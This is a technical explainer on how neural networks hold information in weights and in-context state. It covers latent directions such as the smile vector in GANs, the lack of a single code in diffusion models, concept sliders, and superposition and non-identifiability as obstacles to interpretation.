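# Inspecting and controlling internal representations held in weights and in-context state

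## What is an internal representation, and where in a model can it sit?

An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something else and can stand in for it. For example, a neural network that writes captions for photographs computes many numbers between the picture and the caption, and some of them hold information about what the picture shows. Inspecting a representation means reading that information, and controlling one means changing it to change what the network does.

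How hard it is to inspect or control information depends on where it sits. A conventional program can answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France because a programmer stored the fact in a database, where anyone with access can look it up. A neural network has no such database entry. Its weights determine how it processes the question, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) points out that they do not generally correspond one-to-one to rules.

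### The parts of a model

A neural network is a calculation that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they normally stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Schaerf (2025) explains in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that an image generator uses the same weights for every picture, while its activations depend on the prompt and the random noise from which the picture starts.

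A network computes in layers, each working on the output of earlier ones. Some networks narrow to a bottleneck, a layer with few numbers. Schaerf's example is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers (three in this case) and then rebuilds the picture from them. That list is the picture's latent code, a point in the latent space.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with the keys of the positions it has access to, then takes in a mix of their values, weighted by how well each key matches. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so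 it can reuse them when it produces later tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A model's in-context state is everything it has computed from the current input and carries forward. In a transformer this is mainly the cache, and in a recurrent network it is a hidden state that the network updates at every step. Many language models also write out their reasoning as text before answering, which is called a chain of thought. In latent reasoning, hidden vectors replace some or all of that text.

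### One smile, several forms

An explicit representation is a variable, symbol or text whose meaning someone has fixed in advance and which a person can read directly. One example is the "Smiling" column in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs whose labels come from *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). The column holds 0 or 1 to record whether each face is smiling, and anyone can read or overwrite an entry. CelebA has 202,599 images and 40 such yes-or-no columns, according to *SEMASIA* (2026), a dataset of model activations that includes it.

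A readable label can be wrong. For *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024), researchers trained five classifiers on the smile labels and found around 7,000 images labeled "non-smiling" that the classifiers confidently classified as smiling. They checked 500 of these by hand and judged the classifiers correct more often than the labels.

A latent representation is a vector that the model computes at a known place and whose coordinates have no assigned meaning. In the latent code of a face, a direction can represent a smile even though no single number does. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) finds such a direction by subtracting the average code of all faces that lack an attribute from the average code of all faces that have it. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) applies this method to smiles. Adding the "smile vector"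 to a code makes the decoded face smile, and subtracting it does the opposite. The vector also encoded gender, because 42% of the faces labeled "male" were smiling, compared with 58% of the others. Repeating some images until the two attributes were balanced removed that bias.

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) made the idea more exact by assuming that a flat boundary divides the latent space into smiling and non-smiling codes. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, the face generated from code z should have a smile score of λ(n·z), where λ is a positive constant. Replacing z with z + αn should therefore raise the score by λα. To find n, they generated 500,000 faces and scored them with a classifier trained on CelebA's labels. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a linear boundary to the 512-number codes of 70%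 of them.

In one generator, the boundaries for smile and four other attributes correctly classified over 95% of the held-out extreme faces, but the reported figure for the full range of faces was only "over 75%". A straight boundary works better for broad grins than for faint ones, though some of the drop may come from the scoring classifier's own errors on ambiguous faces. If the smile vector n₁ and the gender vector n₂ are not at right angles, moving a face along one also moves it along the other. To change the smile without this effect, Shen and colleagues use n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂ in place of n₁.

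An implicit representation is information that the weights or the in-context state carry without a designated variable for it. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise over many steps, come close to this for smiles. Such a model can draw a smiling face on request, so it must contain the information, but it has no single code for a smile. Schaerf reports an experiment that generated two pictures side by side and, at every step, inserted one picture's activations at a chosen layer into the other. No layer determined the whole picture. Some layers governed its structure, some its content, and some its surface detail and colour, and the positions of these layers varied between models. Only the weights persist from one picture to the next, and they make it possible for the model to draw a smile.

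A model can also get the smile from its input. In image analogy, a user supplies a face before and after an edit, plus a new face, and the model applies the same edit to the new face. *EditTransfer++* (2026) describes an earlier system that placed the tokens of the example images next to those of the new image so that attention could compare them. The information about what to change is then in the activations computed from the examples, and it is lost when the examples are removed.

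Purely visual cases are rarer than this suggests. In *SIA*, Alimohammadi, Izadpanah and colleagues (2026) train their analogy model with prompts that also name the edits in words. But they note that deleting an edit from the text is not enough to stop it, because the model can infer the edit from the example pair, so they had to build a separate mechanism to suppress it. In *Show Me Examples*, Stracke, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested a harder version, in which a set of images shares a concept that no text names. General-purpose image models did poorly and often made no use of the set, while a model they trained for the task did better.

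### Weights and context as two homes

Information in the weights lasts until someone retrains or edits the model, while information in context lasts as long as the input does. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using the same material. The researchers gave four small language models a history of 50 examples built on invented words, so that earlier training could not supply the answers. In one condition, the history stayed in the context. In another, the researchers trained it into the weights with 2 or 20 steps and then removed it from the context. On questions about a fact from the history, every model scored 100% from context and at most 5% from the updated weights. One of the models still scored only 4.67% with 200 steps.

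This result is about brief updates. Ordinary training does store a great deal of factual knowledge in weights, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes that researchers can draw it out with fill-in-the-blank questions. Niu and colleagues also found a task on which the model did best using both context and weights. It had to compare two numbers and then add or subtract by a learned rule. The smallest Qwen model they tested got 64% right with both, against 26% from context alone and 41% from weights alone (after two training steps). Neurons associated with judging the condition were more active when the history was in context, while neurons associated with the arithmetic were more active when it was in the weights. The researchers measured activity but did not switch any neurons off, so the finding is only suggestive. If it holds up, finding the same information may require a different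 search depending on whether it is in context or in weights.

The distinction between representations held in weights and those held in context is not perfectly sharp. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) shows that a transformer's cache can be described mathematically as a weight update. The model recomputes the step sizes of this update for every query, whereas fine-tuning (further training on new data) makes a single fixed update. The two still differ in practice, because the model builds the cache afresh each time and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

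### Matters of degree, and of vocabulary

Explicit, latent and implicit are points on a scale, and a representation can move along it when someone finds a better way to read it. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) reports a direction inside a diffusion model that increases a smile when its strength is turned up and does the reverse when the strength is negative. Stracke and colleagues' system likewise makes something implicit in the context latent by converting what it infers from a set of images into a compact vector.

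Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use and usability* that how explicit a representation is depends partly on how capable a decoder one allows. The retina's signals contain enough information to identify an object, but extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Similarly, an encrypted file could be said to represent its original contents only for those who hold the key.

Papers also use "implicit" and "explicit" in conflicting ways. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* calls knowledge implicit whenever it exists only in a model's parameters or activations, which would include the smile direction. Baker and colleagues report that neuroscientists often call information "explicit" if one simple step of processing can extract it, and by that standard the smile direction is explicit. Memory research uses "parametric" inconsistently too. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps "parametric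 memory" for the weights and calls caches "contextual memory", while *Learning to Remember* (2026) applies "parametric" to both.

Researchers who study world models, meaning internal models of an environment, define "explicit" and "implicit" in yet another way. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, calls a world model explicit if it has a dynamics function that can be queried to simulate what happens next, and implicit if predictive structure shapes the model's behaviour without such a function. A robot that plans by simulating sequences of latent vectors therefore has an explicit world model in Oh's sense, even if nobody has assigned a meaning to any coordinate of those vectors.

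### When does a network represent something?

With enough numbers to choose from, a researcher can find a pattern in a network that matches almost anything. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) propose criteria for telling a meaningful match from a meaningless one. The criteria concern what happens inside the network, so good performance alone is not enough. For example, a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a lookup table, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

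The definition starts with a world W and an observation process α that turns it into input data X. The network f maps X to an output Y, and one can split it into two stages, f₁ from X to an internal state Z and f₂ from Z to Y. The state Z contains a world model M if there is a map φ from the world to M and a readout g from Z to M such that φ = g∘f₁∘α. This means that describing the world directly gives the same answer as observing it, running the first stage of the network and reading off the internal state. Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand, and g must often be linear. Without a limit on g, the readout could compute the world model itself, and its success would reveal little about the network.

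In the smile example, the model is an autoencoder for portraits. W contains the person in front of the camera, α is the act of taking the photograph, and Z is the latent code. M is whether the person is smiling, φ is a human observer's judgement, and g is a linear readout from the code. The criterion is met when the readout agrees with the observer. Real networks will meet it only approximately, which Li and colleagues accept. A partial match is evidence for a representation that explains part of the behaviour, and miscellaneous rules of thumb may explain the rest.

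Two further conditions exclude trivial matches. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple readout works on the raw input. In cropped and aligned portraits, the mouth is nearly always in the same place, so a linear readout of the pixels might detect smiles quite well. A researcher would need to test one before concluding that the encoder had learned to represent them. A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple readout works on the output. A network whose task is to label smiles doesn't meet this condition, because the label can be read directly from its output.

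None of this shows that the network uses the information it contains. A state might have two parts, one holding a readable model of the world and the other determining everything the network does. Li and colleagues therefore define a causal world model separately. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which its developers found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive text. The neuron determines the sentiment of the text but not which character comes next, and Li and colleagues count that as causal though incomplete. Such a test can be harder in a transformer, because several layers may read and write the same information in the residual stream, and an effective change may have to reach all of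 them.

Philosophers tend to define a representation partly by how the system uses it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, complains that machine learning uses the word "representation" too loosely for it to be useful. He offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a state to be a representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also lists the possibility of error. For example, a state that represents smiling must be able to misrepresent a grimace as a smile.

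Researchers look for readable information with probes, small models that learn to predict a property from activations. They test whether the model uses that information by intervening, for instance by steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations. Whether the information sits in a database column, a latent code, the weights or a cache, researchers can ask whether a readout too simple to compute the information itself can recover it, and whether changing the information changes the model's behaviour in the way the readout predicts.

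## How did representations change from explicit codes to hidden ones?

Engineers who built early image software decided which properties of a picture mattered, such as edges, corners or the distance between the eyes, and wrote code to measure them. Each measurement had a known meaning, so a person could check it. But the software could use only properties that someone had thought of and knew how to measure.

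In the 1990s, researchers derived part of the representation from data. To build face models, they marked the same points, such as the corners of the mouth, on many photographs and applied principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions along which a set of examples varies most. They could then describe a face as the average face plus a weighted sum of a few of these directions. These models could generate and adjust faces, but they worked only on cropped and aligned frontal faces, according to the short history in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024).

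### One code for the whole picture

An autoencoder needs no marked points. Its encoder compresses a picture into a small code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. Training adjusts the weights of both to bring the copy closer to the original. The code is too small to hold every pixel, so the copy can be good only if the code keeps what matters most for rebuilding. This gave researchers learned features for any kind of picture, but not a reliable way to make new pictures, because training does not constrain the gaps between the codes of the training pictures. A random code may fall into one of these gaps and decode to nonsense.

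The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), fills these gaps. Its encoder turns a picture x into a small cloud of possible codes with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution q(z|x), and the decoder has to rebuild the picture from a random point z in that cloud. Training maximises

L = E[ln p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The tutorial *From the Expectation Maximisation Algorithm to Autoencoded Variational Bayes* (2020) explains that the first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture, while the second regularises the codes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the cloud is from a Gaussian p(z) that is the same for every picture. If p(z) has mean 0 and variance 1, a coordinate with mean μ and variance σ² adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the penalty, which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. The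 penalty pulls all the clouds toward the same region and stops them from shrinking to points. Neighbouring clouds overlap, and the decoder learns to produce plausible pictures from codes between their centres. A user could make a new picture by decoding a random z from p(z), though the results were often blurry.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, produced much sharper pictures. A GAN has no encoder. Its generator turns a random vector into a picture, a second network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and training adjusts the generator's weights to make that harder. In the StyleGAN family, the best-known GANs for faces, the vector usually has about 512 numbers, as Schaerf notes in the earlier essay *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024). This vector determines the whole picture apart from some random fine detail.

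A user could therefore edit a picture by moving its vector, as with the smile direction. Researchers also found directions without labels. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, describe how an earlier group applied PCA to a random sample of GAN codes and obtained directions that people could interpret. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Concept Sliders* that some single coordinates in StyleGAN's internal layers controlled details that are hard to put into words. Nobody had designed this separation of attributes, and training on unlabelled pictures cannot guarantee it without further assumptions.

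These models shaped what people expect of a latent space, which Schaerf sums up as four properties. A space is dense if any point drawn from its distribution gives a picture like those in the training data. It is smooth if nearby points give similar pictures. It is organized if the distance between two points matches how similar people find their pictures, and the points between them give mixtures of the two. It is relevant if changing the point noticeably changes the output. Schaerf says the codes of VAEs and GANs have all four properties.

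### Why a diffusion model has no such code

Around 2020, researchers began to move to diffusion models. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) write that diffusion models produce better and more varied pictures than GANs, but lack the continuous edits and separation of attributes provided by a GAN's latent space. Several design choices in diffusion models explain this lack.

One is that the model builds the picture in many steps. For training, researchers take a clean picture x₀ and mix it with random noise n to get

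x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1−α_t) · n,

where α_t falls as the step number t rises, so that later steps are noisier. The network learns to predict n from x_t. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise and asks the network for its noise estimate ε, which implies an estimate of the finished picture, (x_t − √(1−α_t) · ε)/√α_t. The program uses this to compute a slightly less noisy picture and repeats the process, often dozens of times. The network can correct its earlier estimates as it goes, which helps quality. But it also computes a fresh set of activations at every step, so there is a separate latent space for each step.

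The activations are also grids of vectors. In Schaerf's example, a bottleneck consists of 64 vectors in an 8 × 8 grid, and the top-left vector mainly holds information about the top left of the picture. This layout helps the network track where things are, but it also makes the state large. One layer of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, can hold a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,280 numbers each. That makes 327,680 numbers, compared with about 512 in a GAN's code.

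Information can also bypass the bottleneck. Many diffusion models use a U-Net, in which an encoder shrinks the grid and a decoder enlarges it. Skip connections copy the output of each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage of the same size. This preserves fine detail without passing it through the smallest layer, so that layer no longer holds everything the decoder uses.

Finally, the prompt enters at many layers and at every step. A separate text encoder turns each token into a vector, and cross-attention lets every position in the image grid take in information from those vectors. The word "red" can then affect the car without affecting the sky.

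Newer image generators such as FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image have replaced the U-Net with a transformer that has no narrow layer in the middle. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, explain that text and image tokens in these models attend to each other jointly, so information flows in both directions between them.

The prompt and the starting noise can still completely determine a diffusion model's output if the program adds no new noise along the way, as in a method called DDIM. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompt as selecting a distribution of pictures and the noise as selecting one picture from it. The prompt "An image of an elf" covers both Christmas helpers and armoured warriors, and which one appears depends on random numbers that no user can interpret.

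### Testing the candidates

Schaerf checked whether any part of a diffusion model could take the place of the old latent code. The starting noise, the text representation and the compressed image each fall short. (Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, such as a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, and a VAE decoder converts the result to pixels.)

| Candidate | Dense | Smooth | Organized | Relevant |
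|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of a VAE or GAN | yes | yes | yes | yes, to the whole picture |
| Starting noise | yes | partly | no | partly, to composition only |
| Text representation | mostly | mostly | not visually | yes |
| Compressed image | no | no | no | "purely arbitrary" |

The noise is dense because any normally distributed sample produces a proper picture, but a modest change to the sample can suddenly produce a completely different picture. Haas and colleagues, however, report that moving gradually between two noise samples under DDIM gives pictures that vary smoothly between the endpoints. They studied models that take no text, which may partly explain the difference.

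The text representation strongly affects the picture, but its geometry does not follow visual similarity. When Schaerf took a point between the representations of "a dog" and an astronaut riding a horse, the model drew the interior of a room. The text encoder uses the end-of-prompt token's vector as a summary of the whole sentence. This vector is especially smooth but has little effect on the final picture.

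Schaerf compares the compressed image to a JPEG file, because decoding it mostly restores detail. The verdict on its relevance is hard to follow, since the VAE decoder computes the final picture from the compressed image alone. A better reason not to treat it as a latent code in the GAN sense is that it lacks the other three properties.

Schaerf used the swap experiment to test the remaining possibility, the activations of the layers. Swapping a single layer never turned one picture into the other, as it would have if that layer held a complete code. Nearly every model divided structure, content and surface detail among different layers.

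In most models the content layers come before the surface layers, but in Stable Diffusion 1.4 they come after. The layers with the largest effects are late in the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, in the bottleneck and early decoder in Stable Diffusion XL, and entirely in the decoder in Kandinsky. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, which are transformers, also handle content and surface in different layers. So researchers have to locate the content layers separately in each model.

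Schaerf takes this as evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models converge on similar representations because they all learn the structure of the same reality. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the hypothesis is about which inputs a model represents as similar, and two models could agree on those similarities while computing them at different depths. The experiment is better evidence for Schaerf's main distinction, between "synthesis in a strict sense", where one compact space determines the output, and "synthesis in a broad sense", where only the layers together do.

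The divided state is useful for editing. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, copied the contents of two skip connections from one picture into the generation of another. They could make a painted bird resemble a sparrow or an eagle while keeping the overall scene. In *SkipInject*, a summary of that work, Schaerf identifies the third encoder–decoder block as the one that best separates content from style. Swapping the bottleneck, where many researchers had expected to find the picture's meaning, had almost no effect.

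### Directions inside diffusion models

In 2022 Kwon and colleagues named a diffusion model's bottleneck activations across all denoising steps "h-space" and showed that adding a vector there edits the picture. The same vector had the same effect on different pictures, a larger vector had a stronger effect, and vectors for different attributes could be added together. Haas and colleagues then applied PCA to the bottleneck activations of many random faces, one denoising step at a time. The main directions included pose, gender, age and smile. Random directions of the same size had little effect, and larger ones only degraded the picture.

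Haas and colleagues also found edits that PCA missed, such as closing the eyes. For a single face and a chosen region, they calculated which small changes to the bottleneck would alter the network's output most. The directions of these changes are the leading singular vectors of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the bottleneck. Directions calculated from one face had similar effects on others. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) instead trained a set of directions together with a network that had to recognise which one was used. This training favours directions with clearly different effects.

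When Haas and colleagues swapped the whole bottleneck state between two faces and kept the noise the same, high-level content such as gender changed but the background stayed. They concluded that the bottleneck state, or h-space, does not fully encode the image. The much smaller effect in Stable Diffusion probably reflects the difference between the models, since theirs generated only faces and took no prompt. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that bottleneck states in latent diffusion models still form well-separated clusters for different artists throughout denoising, though the bottleneck may not be the main route by which style reaches the picture.

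In models that take a prompt, researchers can also edit the text vectors. Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, had a language model write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". They averaged the vectors of the relevant words in each set of prompts, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1. Adding α times this direction to the vectors of the relevant words in a new prompt changes the expression gradually as α increases. A search procedure chooses the range of α, because small values have no visible effect and large ones change other things too. The method needs no training and performed about as well as methods that do. Like the GAN directions, though, it can pick up correlations, and with pairs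 such as "young woman" and "old man", the age direction also changed gender.

This approach requires a user to name the attribute first. Skierś and colleagues recover directions without named attributes. They take two pictures made from the same prompt, add noise to the first, and compute how the vector for one word would have to change for the network's estimate of the clean picture to move toward the second. After repeating this 10,000 times, they use PCA or a similar method to extract the main directions. They tested the procedure on a small model that draws shapes, where, unlike in a large image model, the full set of attributes that could vary was known. For squares and triangles, the directions they found covered about 95% of the true ones, with few extras. For circles, they also found nearly all of the true directions, but about a quarter of the directions returned were spurious.

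Turri and colleagues studied the coordinates, or channels, in current diffusion transformers whose values are much larger than the rest. Setting these channels to zero ruined the pictures, while zeroing an equal number of weak channels had little effect. Removing very large numbers would disturb most calculations, so a more informative test was to copy the strongest channels from one generation (the source) into another (the target) that began from the same noise but had a different prompt. In FLUX.1-schnell, copying them at every position gave a picture almost identical to the source, with a similarity of 96.3 out of 100 to the source and only 3.1 to the target. Copying them only where the main subject was gave a picture that combined the two, with similarities of 42.4 to the source and 47.5 to the target.

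This is close to a complete code, but a very large one. The copying covers several middle layers at every denoising step, and in most models the best setting used 1,024 channels at each position. The "few channels" in the paper's title are therefore a third of the 3,072 channels in FLUX.1. Just 12 channels were enough to locate the main subject roughly. Their outline had an overlap score of about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.2 for the 12 weakest channels.

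### Concepts as small changes to the weights

Another way to get a slider for an attribute is to put it in the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a change of a restricted form,

W = W₀ + αBA,

where B and A are two thin matrices and α sets the strength. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ has a million entries, but a change of rank 4 needs only 8,000.

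In *Concept Sliders*, Gandikota and colleagues trained one such change per concept. For a prompt such as "person", they took the network's noise prediction and added the difference between its predictions for "old person" and "young person", then trained B and A to reproduce the result. To stop the age slider from changing race, they repeated the comparison for different races, naming the race in both prompts. After training, α works as a slider, and negative values make people younger. Compared with an earlier method that edits through cross-attention, the age slider moved pictures further toward the requested description (a score change of 3.93 against 1.10) and altered the rest of the picture less (0.06 against 0.15 on a measure of perceptual distance). The two methods were equally strong for "rusty", but the slider again altered the rest of the picture less. The researchers could combine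 over 50 sliders without losing quality.

The researchers also trained sliders on pairs of pictures instead of words, including one for the size of people's eyes. They used StyleGAN to make pairs that differed along one of its latent directions, which let them transfer controls from the GAN to the diffusion model. These controls also worked there on pictures other than faces. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) still uses the idea, reversing the sign of a small weight change to switch the lights in a scene between on and off.

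*Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* treated whole models as points in a space. The researchers fine-tuned a diffusion model about 65,000 times, each time on pictures of one person, and recorded each result as a list of 100,000 numbers. They reduced these lists to 1,000 principal components and fitted linear boundaries for attributes from the CelebA labels, much as others had done with GAN codes. Moving a model's weights in the direction perpendicular to a boundary could give its person a beard in every picture the model made of them. The directions for attributes that tend to occur together, such as being male and having a beard, overlapped less when the collection contained more models.

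Gandikota and colleagues' later SliderSpace searches for the attributes automatically. It generates about 5,000 pictures from one prompt, describes them with CLIP (a separate network that represents images and text in one space), finds the principal components of those descriptions and trains a weight change for each. Finding 64 directions takes under two hours on one graphics processor. The results surprised the researchers, according to Adobe Research (2025). They had been making sliders for the parts that a person would draw, such as a dog's eyes or tail, but the model's pictures varied more by how much the dog resembled a golden retriever or a pit bull. Some of that pattern may come from CLIP, since the method looks for variation in CLIP's descriptions.

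These results show that people can still control individual attributes in a diffusion model through its bottleneck, text vectors, large channels or weights. They are weaker evidence about where the model stores a concept, because training a slider shows only that a small change to the weights can produce an effect. The unmodified model might produce it by other means.

### The same change in language

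Language software also began with features that people wrote by hand. A program for finding names in a text might check whether a word starts with a capital letter, ends in "-son" or appears in a list of cities. When it made a mistake, a programmer could see which rule caused it. But the program couldn't tell that "sofa" and "couch" mean nearly the same thing unless someone entered that too.

Word vectors removed much of this work. The best-known method, word2vec, came out in 2013 and assigns each word a few hundred numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, so a program that has learned something about sofas can often apply it to couches. As in GANs, directions had meaning. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". The individual numbers had no assigned meaning, but each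 word still had one vector in a table that anyone could look up and compare with others.

A single vector per word can't distinguish the meanings of a word like "bank". In 2018, the ELMo and BERT models began to compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it, so "bank" got different vectors in "river bank" and "savings bank". Researchers could also train one network on a large amount of text and adapt it to many tasks with little extra data, which improved results on most language benchmarks of the time. As with diffusion models, the representations became harder to inspect, because researchers could no longer look up a word's vector in a single table when it depended on the sentence and the layer.

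BERT usually still needed further training for each task, and often a small task-specific output layer. Larger models made this optional. With GPT-3 in 2020, a user could write an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, and the model would translate, summarise or answer questions without any change to its weights. The model stores most of the facts it uses in its weights, but represents the task in activations computed from the prompt. This made models much more flexible, but engineers no longer define a variable for the task or a list of permitted answers that an inspector could check.

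Models still take text as input and produce it as output. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) regard repeatedly converting between tokens and hidden vectors as a limitation, because many words serve grammar more than content, choosing among fixed tokens discards fine distinctions, and every token requires another run through the whole model. Much of the research they survey removes this conversion from intermediate steps, so that models reason, store memories or exchange information with one another in hidden vectors.

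## Why is a spread-out representation harder to inspect?

Without a bottleneck, researchers have more places to search. But even someone who knows which vector to look at may be unable to interpret it. Several features may share the same numbers, training may leave the meaning of each number arbitrary, and several parts of the network may be able to do the same job. Someone who sees only the model's output also has to determine whether it reveals the internal state at all. These problems need different remedies.

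### More features than dimensions

Neurons would be easy to interpret if each one responded to a single thing. Some neurons in image classifiers do, but according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume, et al., 2022), this seems rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. The paper explains this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

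*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. The directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ have length 1 and lie 120° apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The network stores features of strength f₁, f₂ and f₃ as one vector, h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. To read a feature, one takes the dot product of h with its direction and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU.

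| Active features (strength 1) | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout is exact when one feature is active, but gives half the true value when two are. If at most two features can be active, a better decoder can use that limit to recover the true values in the second case, because each vector then comes from only one combination of strengths. In the third case, the three directions cancel out, leaving the same stored vector as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

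This way of storing features works best when they are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

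Superposition can also make a linear probe score poorly on a feature that is present. Suppose a network stores two on-off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, and each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both features except when both are on, and explain about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are.

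In larger spaces, how wide a layer must be depends on the decoder used to read it. If up to k of d features can be active at once, a single linear map that reads all of them accurately needs a width that grows nearly as k². A decoder that searches for a sparse explanation of each vector can work with a width proportional to k·log(d/k). Sparse autoencoders also rely on sparsity, since they are trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a long list. But these width guarantees are for decoders that are given the feature directions, and in a trained network researchers have to estimate them.

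Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their toy results generalise to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also have other causes. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which random starting weights left several features on the same neuron even though the network had room to separate them. Two features on perpendicular directions can also look mixed if those directions lie at 45° to the neurons, because each neuron then responds to both features, even though no information is lost. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

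### The same pictures from different axes

The 45° case is an example of non-identifiability, where the data fit several representations equally well. Imagine a face generator whose code has two independent coordinates with standard Gaussian distributions, z₁ for smiling and z₂ for age. Rotating the code by 45° gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

These coordinates are also independent and standard Gaussian. A second generator could take u as its code, undo the rotation and then run the original decoder. Raising u₁ would then make a face look older and smile more. But both generators would produce the same faces equally often, so we couldn't tell from unlabelled faces alone which one has the "right" axes.

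Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. If z has d > 1 independent coordinates, with density p(z) = ∏p(zᵢ), then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every new coordinate depends on all the old ones (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j). The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as a uniform distribution on a square. A method that uses only the pictures cannot distinguish z from f(z), and a representation that separates the factors of one must mix those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even infinite data would not help.

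The theorem is about arbitrary data, and real pictures may have structure that favours one set of axes. To test whether existing methods found such axes, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models. They used six variants of the VAE on seven data sets of simple images with known factors, such as shape and position, and ran every setting with 50 random seeds. The method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. The method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed.

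The researchers also could not reliably pick out the good models without labels. Measures such as reconstruction error helped little. When settings that had worked well on one data set by one measure were tried with a randomly chosen data set and measure, they did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials. The images were simple and the models small, so the percentages may not carry over to modern generators. The percentages also concern finding the axes automatically. Someone with labels can still find a smile direction in a mixed code, as Shen and colleagues did. The usual remedy is to add labels or extra assumptions about the data.

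Some parts of a transformer also have no special axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read them by M⁻¹, the axes change but the model behaves identically. They say the residual stream has no special axes either. Layers that apply an operation like ReLU to each neuron separately do have them, because a rotation before that step would change the result, but features may still not line up with those axes.

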